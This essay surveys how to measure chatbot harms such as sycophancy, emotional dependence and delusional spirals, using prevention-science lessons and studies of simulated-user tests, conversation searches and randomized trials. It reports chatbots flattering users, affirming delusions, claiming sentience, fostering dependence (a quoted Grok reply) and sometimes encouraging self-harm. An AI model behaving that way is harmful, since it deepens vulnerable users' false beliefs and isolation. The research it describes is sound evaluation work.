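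By August 2026, OpenAI was testing emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users, whose messages change in response to the model's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the safety tests for that month's ChatGPT update. In these conversations, 96.1 percent of the new main model's messages followed the rules, compared with 98.9 percent for the model it replaced, so violations rose from 11 to 39 per thousand. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so these are not rates for ordinary use. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant, but it did find a significant decline on the equivalent test for self-harm, from 96.7 to 90.1 percent.

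OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the disagreement. As in April 2025, it gave more weight to reassuring results from real users than to a warning from another source. But this time the trials measured undesirable responses, and finding no increase in them is a better reason for reassurance than high approval.

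The same document has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI had promised in 2025 to include it in release testing. The company may run such tests without publishing them, in which case outsiders cannot check the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It also reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. These tests check whether the model's messages break OpenAI's rules. They could catch a chatbot that tells a user she needs nobody else, but they would probably miss a sympathetic reply that breaks no rule and still leaves her feeling that she no longer needs to call her friend.

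## Listing the harms a behaviour could do

The psychologist Thomas Dishion and colleagues at the University of Oregon tested a 12-week program for young teenagers who seemed likely to start using drugs. By the end, the teenagers and their parents were getting along better. If the researchers had measured only that, they could have reported a success, but they had also asked about smoking and collected reports from teachers. Williams (2003) reports in *Grouping High-Risk Youths for Prevention May Harm More Than Help* that a year later, teenagers who had met in groups with their peers were smoking more and behaving worse at school.

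Researchers find only the harms they measure, so they need a list of possible harms before a trial begins. If Ibrahim and colleagues had asked only about blame, they would have found no harm from a sycophantic chatbot. They found harm because, in another experiment, they asked people how satisfying their social lives were.

Measuring everything creates a different problem. Suppose a behavior has no effect, and researchers compare two groups on 20 unrelated outcomes, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each. The chance of at least one false alarm is

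1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

A short list, with a reason written beside each item before the data arrive, keeps that risk down.

### What counts as harm

In 2007 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld proposed three criteria for calling a therapy potentially harmful. Researchers must have shown that it harms clients or other people, the harm must last, and an independent team must have found it too. The second criterion excludes passing discomfort, such as the distress people often feel when they confront a fear in therapy, or the hurt that an honest answer from a chatbot may cause.

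These criteria suit a final verdict but are too strict for an initial list of possible harms, because nobody can have replicated a harm from a model released last week. Lilienfeld's description of the forms harm can take is more useful here. A treatment may relieve one symptom and worsen another. It may hurt relatives while the client is content, as when recovered-memory therapy led people to falsely accuse their parents of abuse. The client may also improve more slowly than without treatment. The woman who quarreled with her friend could feel calmer but still lose the friendship, which would be a loss for her friend too.

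If harm includes slower improvement and time spent on an unhelpful treatment, then all experienced psychotherapists have probably harmed someone, according to *Training implications of harmful effects*. A definition that covers every therapist doesn't help anyone choose between treatments.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) note that existing definitions all fail on some of the standard examples, and that some philosophers want to abandon the concept. Their own definition compares what happened with a default outcome, so whether something counts as harm depends on the choice of default.

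*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares the world with a companion to a world without it and to a world with a more responsibly designed one. A companion does harm if it leaves its user or someone else worse off overall than in at least one of those worlds. In the table of invented quarrels, a woman's closeness to her friend reached 56 with the chatbot, 56 without it, and 65 with better advice. The chatbot did her no harm by the first comparison, but by the second it left her 9 points worse off if a better chatbot could have given that advice. Knox and colleagues also say that merely failing to benefit someone is not harm, which is hard to reconcile with their second comparison.

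Developers can make a useful list without resolving this, but they should write the comparison next to each harm. Researchers can test the claim that "users end up 9 points less close to their friends than they would with a version that suggests calling them", even if they disagree about whether to call the loss a harm.

### Writing down the route to harm

A youth program in England aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. Its evaluators were surprised to find nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls in the program as in the comparison group. The study did not assign sites at random, and many participants dropped out, so the program may not have caused the whole difference. The evaluators later thought of possible explanations. For example, schools had sent some pupils to the program instead of to lessons, which may have made them feel like troublemakers.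 But the evaluators had not planned to measure such effects, so they could not test these explanations with their data.

Public health researchers now have a method for listing a program's possible harms in advance. Evaluators often draw a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which a program should produce its benefits. A dark logic model traces the steps by which the same program could do harm, including the harm it aims to prevent. Researchers then measure each step as well as the outcome. If the outcome is bad but the earlier steps never happened, something else probably caused it. If the steps did happen, the people running the program know which part to change and may not have to abandon it.

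Evaluators can get ideas for the steps by asking how people will react to their circumstances. For instance, staff who must meet a recruitment target may choose whoever is easiest to recruit. Evaluators can also compare the program with similar ones that helped or harmed people, and consult those who know the setting.

For chatbots, those people include users. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people who had experience of mental health problems and reported a bad psychological effect from a chatbot. The researchers used their accounts to compile a list of 19 AI behaviors, 21 psychological effects and 15 circumstances that could matter. One participant described a chatbot that suggested potentially harmful diets to someone with an eating disorder. About half of the incidents had interfered with daily life. Because the survey recruited only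 people who had noticed an incident, it cannot show how common such incidents are, and its list is probably weakest on harms that feel like help.

### Group programs for teenagers

Dishion had no dark logic model for the Oregon program. He expected teenagers to encourage one another to stay away from drugs, but found the opposite. He attributes this to "deviancy training", in which a teenager talks about breaking rules, the others laugh, and the laughter encourages more such talk and eventually more rule-breaking.

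There was already some evidence for the early steps. Dishion, Spracklen and colleagues (1996), in *Deviancy training in male adolescent friendships*, videotaped 186 boys aged 13 and 14 talking with a friend, and noted whether the boys talked about breaking rules and whether the listener laughed. Pairs that reacted more positively to rule-breaking talk also did more of it. When both boys had an arrest record, this talk and laughter tended to follow each other.

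The Oregon trial involved 158 teenagers aged 11 to 14. The researchers randomly assigned 119 of their families to groups for parents, groups for teenagers, both, or materials to study at home, and recruited the other 39 as another comparison group. After three years, those who had met in teenage groups reported twice as much tobacco use as the others, and their teachers reported 75 percent more delinquency. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston found the strongest effect among teenagers who had shown little delinquency at the start. Videotapes suggested that the harm occurred largely before and after sessions and during breaks, when the teenagers undid the benefits of the sessions. An evaluator who checked only whether the leaders taught the lessons properly would have missed this harm.

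In *When interventions harm*, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) combined this trial with a much older one near Boston, the Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study. Starting in 1939, its counselors visited boys at home, helped their families, and sent about half of the boys to summer camp. For boys who went to camp more than once, the odds of a bad outcome relative to their matched controls were about ten to one.

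*Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (Weiss, Caron and colleagues, 2005) challenged both parts of this argument. The counselors had chosen which boys went to camp, and they may have chosen boys who were already doing badly. In Oregon, breath tests for smoking pointed in the same direction as the teenagers' own reports, but the differences were not statistically significant. The differences in teacher-reported delinquency after two and three years were also not significant by the usual standard. The researchers had thought of the harmful effect only after seeing the data.

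Weiss and colleagues also analyzed 66 studies of treatments for children and teenagers with conduct problems. Treatments that included a peer group improved behavior by an average of 0.79 SD, compared with 0.68 SD for the others, and were less likely to have a negative result. Seventeen of the 18 tests for harm from grouping found no support for it. Even the 11 treatments most likely to show harm, which brought together only delinquent or aggressive 10- to 14-year-olds, improved behavior by an average of 0.52 SD. This is good evidence that such groups do not usually make teenagers worse, but weaker evidence that they never do, because the pattern of results suggested that some unfavorable studies were not published.

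*Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) describes a trial of after-school programs at five middle schools, in which observers recorded about 3,000 five-minute periods. Other students generally encouraged misbehavior, especially in loosely organized activities, while the adults mostly reacted neutrally. Yet after a year, students in the program behaved no worse overall than the control group. At one site, the group leader who taught the drug-prevention lessons most faithfully and got along best with the students also smiled and laughed at their stories about drugs. Students at that site were more inclined than the control group to think that illegal and risky behavior was common and acceptable, by 0.30 SD. Gottfredson warns that this may have been a fluke, and proposes an experiment that would randomly assign young people to teachers trained to encourage open discussion of such behavior or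 to teachers who discourage it.

*Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* (Lochman, Boxmeyer and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 360 aggressive children whose schools gave them the same structured program either in groups or individually. Over six years, substance use rose less with individual sessions among children with poor self-control, but less with group sessions among those with better self-control. All the children received the program, so the trial cannot show whether the groups harmed anyone compared with no treatment.

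The claim that grouping troubled teenagers generally makes them worse has not held up, though loosely supervised groups may well harm some of them. A dark logic model can therefore be persuasive and partly right about the steps but wrong about the outcome. The same caution applies to the three AI behaviors below.

### Taking the user's side

A chatbot that takes an upset person's side aims to make her feel understood, but it could harm her in several steps. She might become surer that she was right, which would make her less willing to apologize. She then might not contact her friend, and the friendship might cool. Cheng and colleagues found evidence for the first two steps but did not follow people long enough to observe the others. She might also feel that she has already talked the quarrel through and not discuss it with her sister, who would have told her to call her friend.

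Weiss and colleagues argue that a few hours in a treatment group may add little to the encouragement that delinquent teenagers already get from their friends. Similarly, friends and sisters often take our side, so the chatbot adds to the problem only if it does so more readily or more often than the people the woman would otherwise have talked to.

To test the whole route, researchers could compare this chatbot with an equally warm one that also asks how the friend might see things. Before the first conversation, they should ask each participant whether she wants to keep the friendship, because losing touch with someone who treats her badly might be good for her. A month later, the researchers can ask both friends how close they feel and whether they have been in contact.

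Researchers can dismiss this harm only if the result rules out a loss large enough to matter. Suppose the standard deviation is 20, as before, and the researchers decide in advance that a loss of 3 points in closeness matters. By the formula used for the trial of 200 people, a trial that finds no difference between the groups needs about 350 people in each to rule out a 3-point loss.

### Offering constant comfort

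An AI companion can reassure someone at any hour and as often as he asks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how this might harm him even though every reply looks acceptable. A user keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each time, the assistant acknowledges his distress, learns which explanations he accepts, and tailors its reassurance more closely to him. He gradually finds it harder to consider other explanations. The paper presents this as a possibility to investigate.

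Comfort could also do harm by working too well in the short term. If a man gets relief from the companion whenever he worries, he may get less practice at letting worries pass and confide less in his friends. The companion may also become hard to leave. Knox and colleagues cite users of Replika, a companion app, who felt guilt and shame about abandoning their companions, and reports that companions described themselves as hurt by being abandoned.

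Researchers could miss the harm if they measure the man's distress only before and after each conversation. Suppose it falls from 60 to 45 during every conversation, while his average over the whole day rises from 40 to 44 in three months. Researchers would do better to ask about his distress at random times of day, and to record how often he turns to other people and whether he can go a week without the companion.

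Checking whether heavy users are more distressed could mislead, because distress may cause the heavy use, just as trouble at home or school may have been why a boy went to camp twice. A fairer test would randomly assign people to the companion or to a version that comforts them once and then helps them decide what to do. Constant comfort would be cleared if, after several months, the companion group had no more daily distress and no less contact with other people than the comparison group, within margins fixed in advance. Relief at the end of a conversation would not be enough.

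### Doing the task for the user

When an assistant writes a student's essay, the student saves time and probably hands in a better essay. She also misses the practice, so her writing skill may not develop. Because her essays look good, she and her teacher may not notice until she has to write without help.

The obvious test is to give the student a similar task some weeks later with the assistant switched off. Researchers would compare her results with those of students who received only hints and those of students who worked alone. They should also record how much of each essay she wrote herself, because this kind of harm depends on her having practiced less. If she performs about as well unaided as the others, she was not harmed in this way. Later evidence on lost skills is relevant to how often that happens.

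Losing practice is a harm only if the person needs or wants the skill. Someone who asks an assistant to fill in a tax form may be happy never to learn how. A personal message is different because the recipient may care who wrote it. Sharma and colleagues studied transcripts in which some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. For apologies that an assistant drafts, the list should therefore include whether the sender still stands by the words a week later and how the recipient took them.

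### Who decides what counts as harm

A satisfied user could object that researchers are imposing their own idea of a good life. She wanted sympathy and got it, and it's not obvious why a stranger should decide she ought to have called her friend. The objection has some force, because lists of harms contain ideals that not everyone shares. Knox and colleagues' working list includes less connection with the physical world and a smaller share of social influence coming from humans. A housebound man with a good AI companion might not consider either a loss.

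Much of the objection disappears if researchers judge harm by users' own goals. They can ask participants what they want, such as to stay friends with someone, to sleep better or to pass an exam without help. They should ask before anyone uses the chatbot, because it may change what people want. If the chatbot then leaves participants further from those goals than the comparison version does, researchers can count that as harm without imposing their own standard.

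People's later judgment can also count against their earlier choice. Knox and colleagues give the example of offering a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit, which satisfies a desire the person would rather not have. But later judgment can be mistaken too. Thirty years after the Cambridge–Somerville study, two-thirds of the treated men who answered a questionnaire said the program had helped them. Records of crimes, deaths and hospital treatment showed no such advantage, and the few differences favored the control group. A later opinion is worth most when the person has learned something in the meantime, as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment did when they found out what they had bought.

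The user's approval also doesn't show whether the conversation harms her friend, who never agreed to it and may lose as much from it as she does. Effects on other people belong on the list even when the user is satisfied. They do not automatically outweigh her interests, since leaving a controlling partner hurts the partner and may still be right.

Some cases remain unresolved. Suppose a man spends less time with people after a year of using an AI companion. He never wanted a busier social life, he is still glad of the change, and nobody misses him. Li and colleagues point out that a change in a user is not by itself evidence of harm, and that the standard for calling it harm should be open to scrutiny. Researchers should report that the man spends less time with people and let readers decide whether that is bad.

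## Searching conversations for warning signs

Once researchers have listed the harms a chatbot might cause, the easiest way to look for them is to examine its conversations. Developers can have another AI model play the user before release and search real users' conversations afterward. A test with simulated users might have caught the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update before its release.

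### Tests with simulated users

Flattery and dependence often build up over a conversation, so a test that asks a single question can miss them. In a multi-turn test, one AI model plays a user according to a script, the chatbot replies, and another model, called the judge, scores the replies. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a script for a user who is becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, with lines such as "my friend called but i didn't feel like picking up". Other scripts test for excessive agreement, including one in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) in which a user with depressive thinking invites the chatbot to confirm negative beliefs about themselves.

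*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models this way. The simulated user played one of four characters, such as Ray, a 58-year-old widower, and always began with an ordinary request or small talk. The user then gradually came to treat the chatbot as a person, grow attached to it, rely on it for decisions, or do all three. If the chatbot objected, the user kept trying. In a control condition, the same character showed none of these behaviors. Conversations lasted up to 12 turns, but the user could stop early if the chatbot repeatedly refused to go along or had given in completely.

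The judge scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the behavior) on seven signs, such as accepting the role of a substitute for human relationships. Because some chatbots respond warmly to everyone, the researchers compared each model's scores with its scores in the control condition.

When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models, all except the two Claude models, became significantly more reinforcing than in the control condition. One of the worst replies came from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast: "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Across all 800 conversations, average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. Large and small models from the same company scored similarly, which suggests that training matters more than size.

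These tests are fast and repeatable, but the simulated user has no real friendships that could suffer and escalates only because the script requires it. Real attachment can take months to develop. In a longer trial run of 36 turns, one Grok model eventually supported the user's choice to "live entirely for" it, so the 12-turn tests may understate the problem.

### Whether the judge can see the problem

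Singh and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, judge every reply. The judges ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order. But in 10 of the 24 comparisons between one kind of pressure and the control condition, they disagreed about whether the chatbot had become significantly more reinforcing. In seven comparisons, they disagreed about the direction of the change.

The main reason was that GPT-5.2 gave only 9 percent of replies a zero, while Claude gave 52 percent a zero. Suppose one judge gives a chatbot 0 in the control condition and 1 under pressure, while the other gives it 1 both times. Only the first judge finds an increase, but both could still rank this chatbot below another that scores 2 throughout. The test is therefore better evidence about which chatbots are more reinforcing than about how much pressure changes them.

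Claude Sonnet 4 was the primary judge and also played the user, so the Claude models' good scores could reflect favoritism. GPT-5.2 ranked the models similarly, which makes this less likely, but the researchers have not yet compared either judge with human raters.

Developers usually train judge models partly on human preferences, and people often prefer replies that take their side, so a judge may mistake a harmful reply for a kind one. Using several judges does not help if they all share the bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes one such bias shared by AI judges. Their ratings of a model's behavior tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behavior did not.

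Comparing AI judges with human raters can expose biases that only the AI judges have. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that a judge can also inherit flaws from the human judgments used to validate it. Many raters would probably approve of the reply to the woman who canceled on her friend, and a judge that agreed with them perfectly would too.

AI judges can detect harm in some replies that users might like, since they gave the Grok reply the worst possible score. Narrow questions help, such as whether the reply encourages the user to consult the chatbot before anyone else. For subtler harms, developers should also test the judge on replies whose effects researchers have already measured. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, for example, a chatbot that took the user's side made people less willing to make amends. If a judge cannot distinguish that chatbot's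 replies from the comparison chatbot's, developers should not rely on it to find this harm, however closely its ratings match those of humans.

### Anthropic's search of 1.5 million conversations

Measuring how often a problem occurs in practice requires real conversations, not simulated users. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of distortion. The table shows how each kind could appear in the woman's quarrel and gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

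| Kind of potential | What might happen in the quarrel | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot assures her that her friend is manipulative, having heard only her account | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | She lets the chatbot decide whether she behaved badly | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The chatbot writes a message ending the friendship, and she sends it unchanged | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

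The researchers call this disempowerment potential because the chatbot's influence may not do any harm. The friend may really be manipulative, and the message may say exactly what the woman wants.

The search had four stages:

1. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained, or 7 percent.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from none to severe on the three kinds of potential. It also rated four circumstances that might increase the risk: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. If the potential was at least moderate, the model looked for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.
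3. The same model summarized what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group. The researchers could then study common patterns without reading private conversations.

To check the ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level for 74 percent of the 350 ratings and came within one level for 96 percent. Even a one-level difference can matter, because it can separate moderate from severe. In a separate check, the first stage removed about 12 percent of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe in potential.

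Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At least moderate potential for some kind of harm was more common in conversations on personal topics, appearing in about 8 percent of those on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, the most common topic. A developer who looked only at the overall average would underestimate the risk to people who seek personal advice.

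In conversations with reality distortion potential, the chatbot confirmed what the user already believed more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. The confirmed beliefs were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. Users usually asked for this confirmation and then built on it. They also tended to ask for the moral verdicts and ready-made messages they received. Training a chatbot to stop volunteering such opinions would therefore not be enough.

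The study covers only Claude, and its lead author worked at Anthropic. The researchers published their instructions for rating conversations so that others could repeat the analysis. But companies hold most of the data, so outsiders often have to use older public collections. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for instance, sampled 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that ends in May 2024.

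### Approval before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had above-average approval rates.

Approval instead fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. This is partly true by definition, because the signs included expressions of regret, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Approval also fell when users seemed to have adopted value judgments that were not their own. That result is less certain, because the researchers could not find a real example of this problem when they developed the classifier for it.

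Users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them continued to give above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the beliefs. Approval ratings can reveal harm that users regret, but can be misleading when users haven't noticed the harm.

The researchers then tested whether a preference model would steer Claude away from disempowering answers. They created 360 artificial conversations in which such answers were likely, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. Another model labeled the disempowering ones. They then selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

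Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but that training did not reliably discourage disempowerment. It did not strongly encourage disempowerment either, as training on raw approval ratings might. The labels were noisy, with similar answers sometimes labeled differently, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result still gives developers a reason not to use a general preference model as the judge in a safety test.

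### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose that 0.076 percent of conversations truly have severe reality distortion potential. A classifier detects 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of the others (its specificity). In a million conversations, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
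|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 684 | 76 | 760 |
| No severe potential | 9,992 | 989,248 | 999,240 |
| Total | 10,676 | 989,324 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged conversations that are true cases is

684 ÷ 10,676 = 0.064, or about 6 percent.

Whether this is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If a person reads the flagged conversations, they will find one true case in every 16, far better than the one in about 1,300 they would find by reading at random. But if the chatbot automatically warns every flagged user that they may be losing touch with reality, about 15 of every 16 warnings will be mistaken.

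False alarms also make it hard to compare two versions of a chatbot. If a new version doubled the number of true cases to 1,520, the number of flags would rise only 6 percent, from 10,676 to about 11,350. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 1.07 percent would have almost the same effect, so developers could easily dismiss a real doubling as classifier error.

A second check that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes will keep about 616 of the true cases and only 100 of the false alarms, so 86 percent of the remaining flags will be correct. But two AI models may well make the same mistakes, such as mistaking a story about a conspiracy for the user's real beliefs. Another option is to search where the problem is more common. If severe cases were five times as frequent in conversations about relationships, about a quarter of the flags there would be correct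 after a single check.

Anthropic's classifier must have had a much lower false-alarm rate than the classifier in this example, or it would have flagged more than 1 percent of conversations. But the reported 0.076 percent is the share of conversations it rated as severe, which may differ from the true rate. If it wrongly flagged one in every 2,500 ordinary conversations, these errors would account for 400 of the 760 flags per million. Fifty labeled conversations are far too few to rule this out. Researchers would need to check about 7,500 ordinary conversations and find no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in 2,500.

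### Conversations of people who developed delusions

Harmful conversations are rare, so researchers can find them more easily by starting with people who report harm. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the chatbot's model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The researchers used an AI model to search the logs for 28 features, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

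The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70 percent of their messages, and in 21 percent they implied that they were sentient. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned sources of help in 56 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10 percent. The paper gives two different figures, 17 and 33 percent, for how often the chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts.

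Two of the researchers read every message that the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. Without this check, the count of violent messages would have been over 60 percent too high. The researchers could not tell from the flagged messages how many others the software had missed.

These numbers may not hold for chatbot users in general, because many participants came from a support group or had appeared in news stories, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions. The 70 percent figure for sycophancy also includes messages that only summarize what the user said, which chatbots do in many harmless conversations. The study had no comparison group. To find out whether sycophancy was unusually common, researchers would need logs from similar people who used chatbots as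 heavily without developing delusions.

The logs also can't show what caused the delusions. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already deeply involved may write more of these messages and talk for longer. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes the lead researcher, Jared Moore, as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. The logs do provide strong evidence that chatbots affirmed dangerous ideas when a person needed someone to question those ideas.

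Conversation logs are also useful for testing newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users and had each model write the next reply at many points in the conversation. The original chatbot showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, 86 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.4.

Much of this apparent improvement comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts. They looked for places where the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies would probably look better through regression to the mean. When they ran GPT-4o on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50 percent, although it had written most of the original replies whose source was known. The new runs also lacked the original product's memory and settings, which may have contributed to the drop. Comparing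 GPT-4o's 50 percent with GPT-5.4's 16 percent is fairer, and still shows a large improvement.

Some of the danger returned in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30 to 41 percent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpt. A chatbot that responds safely in a short test may therefore respond less safely to a user who has been talking to it for weeks.

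### What happened to the person

Warning signs in a conversation do not always lead to harm. The students in Gottfredson's study encouraged one another's misbehavior but did not behave worse overall a year later. Many conversations that Anthropic's classifier rated as severe may also have caused no harm. For example, a user may ask for a harsh verdict on her partner, then calm down overnight and ignore it.

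A conversation with few warning signs can also lead to harm. A classifier would probably rate the sympathetic reply to the woman in the quarrel as mild at most, but she might lose a friend because of it. The ratings measure how extreme a conversation is, which may have little to do with how much it harms the user.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and against their own values in 0.018 percent. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people may regret an action without returning to tell the chatbot. They also examined each conversation separately, so if the woman mentioned a month later that she was lonely, their method would not connect this with the earlier advice.

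Developers could catch some of these cases by linking a user's conversations over time, with her permission. They would still miss people who stop using the chatbot and people who never realize that its advice harmed them. The woman cannot report that the chatbot ended her friendship if she believes her friend ended it. Health records may reveal some severe cases, but they will not show that a friendship has cooled.

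Developers can use transcripts to decide which behavior to test first and with whom. The Claude study, for example, is a good reason to test how a chatbot's side-taking affects people who ask for relationship advice. But even a complete record of a user's conversations wouldn't show how the user would have fared otherwise. To find out whether side-taking harms these people, researchers have to give some of them a chatbot that behaves differently.

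## Random assignment and the choice of comparison

Researchers who give some people a side-taking chatbot must also decide what the other group gets: a chatbot that criticizes or stays neutral, a search engine, a person to talk to, or nothing. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start whichever they choose, but each comparison measures a different effect. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the choice can change the sign of the effect, so the same chatbot can look harmful in one trial and helpful in another.

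Suppose researchers randomly assign people who have just quarreled with a friend to one of six ways of dealing with it, then ask them to rate their willingness to make amends from 1 to 7. The averages are invented.

| What people did after the quarrel | Average willingness | Effect of the side-taking chatbot compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Used a side-taking chatbot | 4.5 | |
| Used a chatbot that criticized them | 5.0 | −0.5 |
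| Used a neutral chatbot | 4.7 | −0.2 |
| Looked for advice with a search engine | 4.6 | −0.1 |
| Talked to a loyal sister | 4.4 | +0.1 |
| Brooded alone | 4.2 | +0.3 |

Side-taking makes people less willing to apologize than the critical chatbot does, but more willing than brooding does. Two researchers who each used a different one of these comparisons would therefore correctly report opposite effects.

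Tappin describes an experiment in the Journal of Consumer Research in which people spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model), talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups and did not fall in the other two. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. The study did not compare it with a friend or relative, who might have reduced loneliness more than either.

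Doing nothing for the comparison group is not always neutral. Tappin also discusses a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted to treat mental health problems. After four weeks, its users' symptoms had improved more than those of people on a waiting list. But knowing that help exists and having to wait for it can be stressful. If waiting made some people worse, the trial overestimated Therabot's benefit.

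### Which question each comparison answers

| Comparison | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Are people better or worse off for using this AI at all? | It does not show which behavior is responsible, and people fill the gap in different ways |
| Neutral AI | Does taking a side change the effect of the conversation? | Users may not see the reply as neutral |
| The same AI with one behavior changed | Should the developer change this behavior? | Both versions could be better, or worse, than no AI |
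| Search engine | Does it matter that people get advice in a conversation instead of looking it up? | People find and read different pages |
| A person | Does the AI do better or worse than the person it might replace? | A stranger, a therapist and a sister give different answers |

A developer deciding whether to make a chatbot less agreeable needs to change only that behavior, while a university deciding whether to offer students a chatbot needs to know what they would use instead. Tappin argues that anyone studying the effect of chatbots on society should compare them with what people would otherwise have done, which for most people is probably not asking strangers on the internet to judge them.

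Researchers know little about what chatbots replace. People may not remember or accurately report what they would have done instead, and records of online activity leave out offline conversations, such as a talk with a neighbor. The alternatives also change as more people use AI. Tappin points out that the friend someone would have called may now be busy using a chatbot.

The choice of comparison also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin found no explanation of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. It could mean without AI, with another version of the same AI, or with other sources of advice, and a court could reach a different verdict under each reading.

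### Changing one behavior

Cheng and colleagues ran the best-known trials of sycophantic advice, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They wrote in their summary that the models did this "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American reported this as "49 percent more likely" in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The paper's charts show that the 49 figure is a difference in percentage points.

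On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The Decoder reads the chart the same way, with individual models from 38 to 55 points above humans. The two readings give very different rates for the models:

48 percentage points more: 39 + 48 = 87 percent

48 percent more: 39 × 1.48 = 58 percent

The paper also used Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51 percent of these cases. The human rate was zero by design, so the percentage increase is undefined. The headline figure of 49 lies between these two gaps, and readers who take it as a relative increase will underestimate how much more often the models agreed.

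The researchers then tested the effect of such agreement on 2,405 people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit dilemmas in which the community had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either supported or criticized the poster's actions. In another experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a supportive or critical chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how the supportive version changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

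| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

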